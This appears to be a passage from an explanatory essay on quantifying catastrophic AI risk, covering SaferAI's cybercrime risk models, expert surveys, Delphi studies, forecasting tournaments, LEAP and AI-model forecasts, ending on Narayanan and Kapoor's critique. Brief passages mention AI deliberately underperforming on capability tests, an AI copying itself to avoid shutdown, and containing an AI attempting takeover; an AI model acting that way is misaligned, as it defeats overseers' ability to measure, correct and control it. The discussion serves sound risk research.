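Expected harm depends on the mean. If the 16 combinations were 16 worlds, on average one of them would end in disaster, even though the typical world has a risk below 1%. The formula that Ord and colleagues used for flawed safety arguments is also a mean of this kind. The median is useful for judging whether the risk is more likely than not to be small. That question leads to Bates's advice that funders should spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and on studying the steps that would reveal this, such as whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take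 over.

The 1.6% is therefore too low to use as a probability in the argument for restriction. The mean of Bates's simulated chains was about 9.6%. Even that may be too low, because the method combines one person's answer to the first step with other people's answers to the rest, as if the answers were unrelated. Keeping each respondent's six answers together gives a mean of about 17%. Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to correlated steps and calls for better statistical work.

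### A six-step method for AI risks

AI companies commonly test whether a new model has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it does. These tests don't show how much harm to expect. In December 2025 a team at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published a method for estimating it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as

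frequency of attempts × probability that the whole chain succeeds × harm if it does

They have tested the method mainly on cybercrime, where it has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories they considered allow 560 combinations, far too many to model.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate, and join the steps of the attack with AND and OR gates.
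3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from incident reports and other records.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what each quantity would become if attackers had an AI that could solve the tasks up to a given level of difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For example, suppose that 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, that 2% succeed, and that each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four numbers by 30%, the expected damage rises to $57 million, because 1.3⁴ is about 2.9. Testing one ability at a time could easily miss an increase like this.

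For each quantity, the experts give a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and say how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. Because each run uses only one expert's ranges, it never mixes an optimist's answers with a pessimist's, whereas Bates's method did.

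The ranges matter because a best guess is usually the single most likely value, which can be far from the mean. For a quantity such as the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues use a curve with the mean

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the limits. If the most likely number of attacks is 20 and the limits are 10 and 150, the mean is 40. Multiplying best guesses would have used 20.

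### Results for cybercrime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They compared attackers without AI to attackers with the best models of October 2025. They also considered a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in their two benchmarks, one made up of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws.

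Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the models of October 2025, most of all in amateur phishing. It was significantly higher still with the hypothetical AI. No single factor explained the increases. A factor that was crucial in one scenario often mattered little in another, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. One reason was a judgement that the AI tools of the time would hinder the attackers. Another was that the estimates for attackers with AI often had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean. In the example above, raising the best guess from 20 to 22 attacks while narrowing the limits to 15 and 35 lowers the mean from 40 to 23. The drop in these two scenarios is therefore weak evidence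 that AI reduced the risk.

Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. The team approached 43 specialists, and the nine who took part each had to make 50 estimates. An AI model simulating various experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. Where both made estimates, the humans' estimated increases were much larger than the model's, in some places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

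Some of the known faults push the estimates up and others push them down. The models leave out improvements in defence, so they may overstate the damage. They set the leak term to zero, which excludes every route missing from the model. They probably also understate the damage if it has a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are common enough to dominate the average. The experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, and few people can judge by intuition how much a very rare, enormous attack adds to it.

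### Choosing what to model

Modelling a few scenarios in detail can miss the most important one. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic way to search for scenarios. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They ask what could go wrong both if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it. They then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from the harms to the system, and record their reasoning in a workbook.

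The result is a set of broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude, whereas SaferAI's method gives a spread of dollar amounts. To estimate likelihood, assessors multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Broad bands suit the quality of the evidence, but they would hide a change like the rise from $20 million to $57 million. Murray and colleagues also warn that such a thorough search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

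Researchers have not settled how to build these models under either approach. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published a list of open problems drawn from a workshop with 22 experts. One problem is how to handle correlations between the quantities in a model. A model with 5 quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with 10 quantities has 45. Most modellers assume that all the pairs are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating every correlation would add so many new guesses that the model might become less reliable.

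The modelled scenarios may also cover only a fraction of the ways things could go wrong, in which case their total is a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a government choose between two defences, but it cannot show that a system is safe. For dangers such as loss of control over AI, nobody can say how much of the risk is missing, because there are no past cases to compare with the list of scenarios.

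The models also describe a single point in time, whereas attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. Modellers can add these reactions, but then they have even more quantities to estimate. Several participants doubted that extra detail was worth having when the data were so poor. One alternative is to build several simple models on different assumptions. If their estimates of annual damage differ but the same defence ranks first in all of them, that ranking may be good enough to act on.

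### Checking the models

Actuaries can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, and researchers can partly check models of cybercrime in the same way. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage by ten and yearly losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI can solve the whole benchmark of real software flaws, and security firms should be able to detect the rise. The check is imperfect because AI and the defences against it keep changing together, and victims often keep attacks secret. As more criminals use AI, it also becomes harder to find out what they would have done without it.

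Researchers can test individual steps more directly. In an uplift study, some volunteers attempt a task with an AI system and others without one, and the difference in their results gives a measured value for one part of the chain. SaferAI's team also tested its review process by falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to a security expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers would notice a badly wrong estimate, though it comes from one expert in a field with plenty of past cases.

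Tests of AI ability can also understate what an AI can do, either because testers don't bring out all its abilities or because the AI deliberately performs badly. The estimates in every model that relies on those tests will then be too low for all the steps at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in a model that included it.

Modellers cannot run an uplift study on the most capable state spies or check the probability of a permanent AI takeover against past takeovers. For such steps, they can still vary each input and see how far the result moves. If a large change in one input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters little. They can also compare models that different teams have built independently, although teams that share a mistaken assumption may agree and still be wrong.

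## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models

When nobody can count past cases or test a step directly, its probability has to be estimated by judgment. Structured elicitation asks people for probabilities under fixed rules. Everyone answers the same precisely worded question, often with reasons. A survey usually asks each person once. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Some forecasting tournaments pay prizes for accurate or persuasive forecasts.

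The next step is aggregation, or combining the answers. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%. The mean is 12.6%, and about four-fifths of it comes from the person who said 50%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used, gives 2.9%. The median would still be 2% if the most worried person had said 99%, so it summarizes well what a typical member of the group thinks. But expected harm depends on the mean, provided each of the five is equally likely to be right. Most of the studies below report medians, and where they report both, the mean is higher.

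Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their excellent records on questions that can be scored this way, mostly with answers due within two years.

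Such records are very weak evidence of how well someone estimates tiny probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, and the score on a single ordinary question can outweigh that difference. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 independent questions without a single event to show that a forecaster's 1% was too high, and there will never be that many about extinction.

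### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

In January 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part.

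The main question asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was 5% and the mean was 9%. Since extinction was only an example, some respondents may have been thinking of other disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship.

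Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions at random:

- The first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median was 5%.
- The second asked for the probability that this happens because people cannot control advanced AI. The median was 10%.
- The third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years. The median was again 5%.

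Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction through loss of control cannot be higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall. The pattern resembles Tversky and Kahneman's result about Poland, where adding a cause made an event seem more likely. But the effect was smaller than the medians suggest. People like round numbers, so the median jumped from 5% to 10% even though the share who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%.

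Changes in wording had much larger effects on forecasts of how soon AI will outperform people. Respondents who named the year by which this had a 50% chance of being possible put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task, but in 2116 when it was about machines doing every job, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the forecasts.

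### Who answered, and what they were worried about

Only 15% of the invited researchers responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who thought the result was biased. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part because many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already expected doom. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, and noted that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed to the survey's funding from organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a major threat to humanity.

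Grace and colleagues reply that a response rate of about 10% is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. They paid participants and revealed little about the content in advance, and most groups they compared responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of AI that surpasses people, which means few can have been campaigners. Seniority made little difference to the answers, which weakens Mitchell's objection.

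The response rate matters less for some conclusions than for others. In the survey, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Even if none of the researchers who didn't respond would have done so, that is around 1,000 published AI researchers, or about 6% of everyone invited. The survey therefore shows the worry extends well beyond a few prominent people, whatever the typical researcher thinks. Dietterich's other objection is harder to answer. He doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis, and Grace and colleagues agree that nobody has an established method for making these judgements well.

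A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam (2025) reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed mentioned existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs.

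The two surveys don't contradict each other, although Karanam presents the UCL result as a correction to headlines about extinction. A researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. When respondents to the 2023 survey rated eleven dangers, they too were most concerned about false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. The UCL question doesn't prompt respondents to think about extinction, so its result is good evidence that few researchers are preoccupied with the subject, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the probability.

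*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents said a slower rate of progress would make them most optimistic. The two surveys asked different questions, so the increase may not mean that researchers have changed their minds. People can also want slower progress for reasons other than catastrophe.

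### Two specialist groups

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. The study divided AI risks into 24 kinds, and each expert rated the kinds they knew about. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy.

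For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into an overall probability. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the researchers never asked for the combined probability, and the categories overlap, so a single AI-designed bioweapon could count under two of them.

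The Delphi study is unusual because it asked for probabilities both with and without precautions, which correspond to p₁ and p₀ in the inequality for restriction. With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, and the figure for misaligned AI fell by 8 points to 9%. These differences are hard to use because the survey described the efforts in one sentence, so one expert may have imagined better testing of AI models and another a treaty.

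In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in work on existential risk polled attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think a danger is negligible seldom build a career on preventing it, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general think. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

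### The persuasion tournament

Discussion with outsiders might lower experts' risk estimates if those are high because of who chooses to enter the field, or raise the outsiders' estimates if the experts know something they don't. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this with 169 people from June to October 2022. Experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and existential risk debated with superforecasters in teams, and could win money for persuading others.

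According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the median chance of extinction was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants who were more worried about AI were usually also more worried about engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so some of the gap may come from a general outlook on danger rather than anything specific to AI.

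Few participants changed their minds. The experts were an unusual group, since 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at a rate of 51% compared with 19%. Some participants complained about the format. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of them known only by anonymous usernames, and forgetting the argument in the meantime.

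The institute also surveyed college graduates and found a far larger wording effect than any in the survey of AI authors. When the question included examples of unlikely events expressed as odds, estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than when people gave percentages. Perhaps a percentage makes people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds make them think of lotteries. If so, some of the experts' 5% figures may also come from the format of the question.

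An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with odds. A forum reader replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates a thousandfold. In the survey of AI authors, the respondents who had thought most about AI risk gave higher probabilities, which is some evidence against the idea. That evidence is limited, because people who already believe in a danger are likely to spend more time thinking about it. Asking experts the same question in both formats would test the effect directly.

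### Why more discussion did not help

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts. They had eight weeks, with video calls and background reading, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many of the participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

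The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. Someone's current probability has to equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% sees a 5% chance that testers will find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would then move to 1%. Without such a finding by 2030, the sceptic should move to about 0.053%, because 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.053% ≈ 0.1%. The finding would raise the sceptic's estimate tenfold, but the sceptic doesn't expect it, so on average the question is likely to settle little.

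A question much like this one was among the best cruxes they found, yet learning its answer should close the gap between the groups by only about 5%. The groups already agreed about much of the future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI at 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%.

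Much of the disagreement was about the reference class. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict anything. One forum reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, because the historical record supports the opposite prediction. Another agreed that this was probably right, but replied that an argument is probably not good enough if it doesn't persuade people with good records and little to lose. That reply is stronger if good short-term forecasters are also better judges of distant risks.

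### The first 38 results

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

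The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had predicted 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in all of these technologies, which was correct only for AI. Their better results on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting rapid change.

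Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not clearly beat the trend rule either. This supports aggregating forecasts on ordinary questions, but aggregation doesn't remove an error that most of the group shares, such as underestimating AI.

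Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the results support neither the lower estimates nor the higher ones. Some readers might have favored the lower estimates because, in 2022, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts had given them. With so few questions, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

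In some forecasts, superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In spring 2026, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. As a separate question, the institute asked its current panel how much an estimate of catastrophe should rise if AI progresses faster.

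### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It counted an event as an AI catastrophe if AI directly caused it and it killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two conditions:

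| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed 10% of humanity.

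A reader can use the table to calculate how news about AI progress should change a risk estimate. Suppose someone considers only these two conditions and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Their estimate of the risk by 2050 is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. If they then raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the estimate rises to 3.4%. Even this large change in expected progress less than doubles the estimate, which helps explain how forecasters can be badly wrong about benchmarks and change their estimates of catastrophic risk only a little.

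The fivefold difference between the rows is not an estimate of what slowing AI down would achieve. A world where AI progresses slowly because the remaining problems are hard differs in many ways from one where governments slow it by law.

Panel results can also be misread. LEAP had earlier asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had most closely matched the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that it was not one, since someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most will not. The institute corrected the report in November 2025.

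The superforecasters in the 2026 round were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a median 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. It is therefore hard to dismiss the superforecasters' low extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament as a general refusal to believe that AI is dangerous.

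### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. AIRO takes the median of four models' probabilities. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

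On 10 September their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The LEAP experts' unconditional forecasts were lower, at 0.3% by the end of 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

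The two sets of figures also imply different patterns of risk over time. The LEAP medians imply a fairly steady risk of somewhat less than 0.1% a year. In AIRO's figures, the risk starts at 0.01% in the first year, averages about 0.14% a year for the rest of the decade, and doubles to 0.28% a year between 2030 and 2050. If AIRO's pattern is right, safe years before 2030 will be weak evidence about the risk afterwards.

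The main argument for consulting AI models is their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark. Models can also answer hundreds of questions without getting tired and update their forecasts after new events.

This record doesn't easily extend to catastrophes, because a benchmark can score only questions whose outcomes are known. Among tournament participants, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to estimates of existential risk, and nobody has shown that AI models are different.

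The four models are also not independent sources. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them can find human experts' published estimates on the web. Their answers may also depend on how the companies trained them to discuss the dangers of AI. Agreement between AIRO and LEAP would therefore add less evidence than agreement between two independent groups of people. The institute calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking humans.

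### Comparing the figures

The answers below are medians unless the table says otherwise.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% and 3% |
| Superforecasters and all experts in the tournament, 2022 | Any catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 9% and 20% |
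| 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts, April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| 2,704 AI authors, October 2023 | AI that surpasses people has an "extremely bad" effect, such as extinction | None | 5% (mean 9%) |
| 661 of the same authors | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment because people cannot control AI | None | 10% |
| 3,718 AI researchers in the UCL survey, published 2025 | Existential risk is what worries them most | None | 3.4% of answers, not a probability |
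| Experts from a panel of 272, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| 59 leaders in work on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
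| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Four AI models in AIRO, September 2026 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |

Some apparent trends come from a change in who answered. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while the LEAP experts gave 10% in 2026. The tournament had recruited specialists in nuclear war, disease and existential risk, whereas LEAP's panel consists of experts on AI, so the lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean the world became safer.

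The largest gap between estimates for 2030 is between the Delphi study's 21.5% and LEAP's 0.3%, and much of it comes from their different thresholds. The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, roughly 800 times fewer deaths than LEAP requires. LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a closer match because it includes the same $100 billion threshold. LEAP's experts gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance of coming by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. This is much closer to the Delphi figure but still lower, even though LEAP's question covers every kind of AI-driven event and requires only 50 deaths.

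Definitions that combine deaths and money also differ in how they weigh the two. LEAP's question about smaller disasters sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which works out to $2 billion per death. The Delphi study uses one million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Fifty deaths are much easier to reach than $100 billion in damage, so many of the events that count in LEAP's question would be fatal accidents. In the Delphi study, the damage threshold is easier to reach, and a cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.

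## Whether these probabilities are good enough for policy

Researchers have estimated the probability of catastrophe from counts of past events, physical theory, chains of steps and expert judgement, and their estimates for a single hazard can differ by orders of magnitude. A government that wants to act on the probability premise has to know how good these estimates are and decide how good they need to be to justify limiting what people may do.

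### Ten methods compared

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods on four criteria: rigour, or how well the method uses the limited evidence; how well it handles uncertainty; utility, or whether its results are convincing and help people choose policies; and accessibility, or whether a small research group could apply it.

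| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as inferring humanity's future from the length of its past | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
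| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Surveys that give some experts more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi studies | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks (like fault trees, but the parts can depend on each other) | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | High | Very low |

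Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that the ratings follow a pattern. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he observes that the methods with the best results are the hardest to use, and concludes that there are "no shortcuts to good risk analysis". (Weighted surveys are an exception, since they are hard to run and still score poorly.)

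Extra effort may not make probabilities for AI risk good enough for policy. A team with more money can adapt a climate model to study extreme warming, but nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of AI. Beard and colleagues found that all their AI sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, and they urged researchers to use more structured methods. Later tournaments and Delphi studies did so. The participants' reasons are now much easier to examine, but their estimates are still far apart.

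Baum also pointed out that most of the 67 claims don't measure the probability of a disaster at least as bad as the collapse of civilisation, which is what interested Beard and colleagues. Many are estimates for an event such as a nuclear war, whatever its consequences. If a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening and would have a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the probability of civilisation ending this way is 0.1%. Quantifying the risk therefore also requires research on what happens after the event.

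### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are unfit for public policy, however carefully people make them. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, starts from the idea that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, theory, or personal judgement.

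Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases, and a different choice of data might change their estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk from AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even a large dataset may not include events close to the scale of extinction. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the frequency of attacks falls steadily as the death toll rises. Extending that trend line to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude, and the line has to continue for another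 seven to reach extinction. If it curved very slightly downwards, the probability could be 1,000 times lower.

Theory can sometimes bridge such a gap. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and because impacts are purely physical, they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Some AI forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person will need about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption has much less support than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such a machine.

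This leaves judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares this to a room of cardiologists whose estimates of the chance of heart failure, based on the same scans, range from 0.1% to 99%. The comparison is a little unfair, because cardiologists can check their predictions against thousands of earlier patients. Without such records, forecasters may disagree more because evidence is missing than because they are incompetent.

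A good record on other questions might justify trusting a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another, since nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. They also argue that a track record hardly ever shows whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never answers below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which of the two is better.

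The figure of a trillion is so high largely because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event less than 1% likely. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, roughly a thousand would be enough. The objection still stands, because nobody has even a thousand settled questions about global catastrophes.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Their argument from scoring rules is weaker. They think that because some rules impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, a forecaster with a wide range of possible values should report one near the top. But as their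 footnote explains, such rules reward reporting the mean, which is the figure that expected harm depends on.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is a political one, that a government in a liberal democracy may not take away freedoms because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This matters most when a policy puts a heavy burden on a few people. If officials banned open models, which anyone can download and run, they would owe an explanation to the people and companies that benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of extinction as research, or to a company using them in its own decisions. They also accept forecasts of AI's effects on the economy, because later events can show whether those forecasts were right. But they want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible".

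### Their position since 2024

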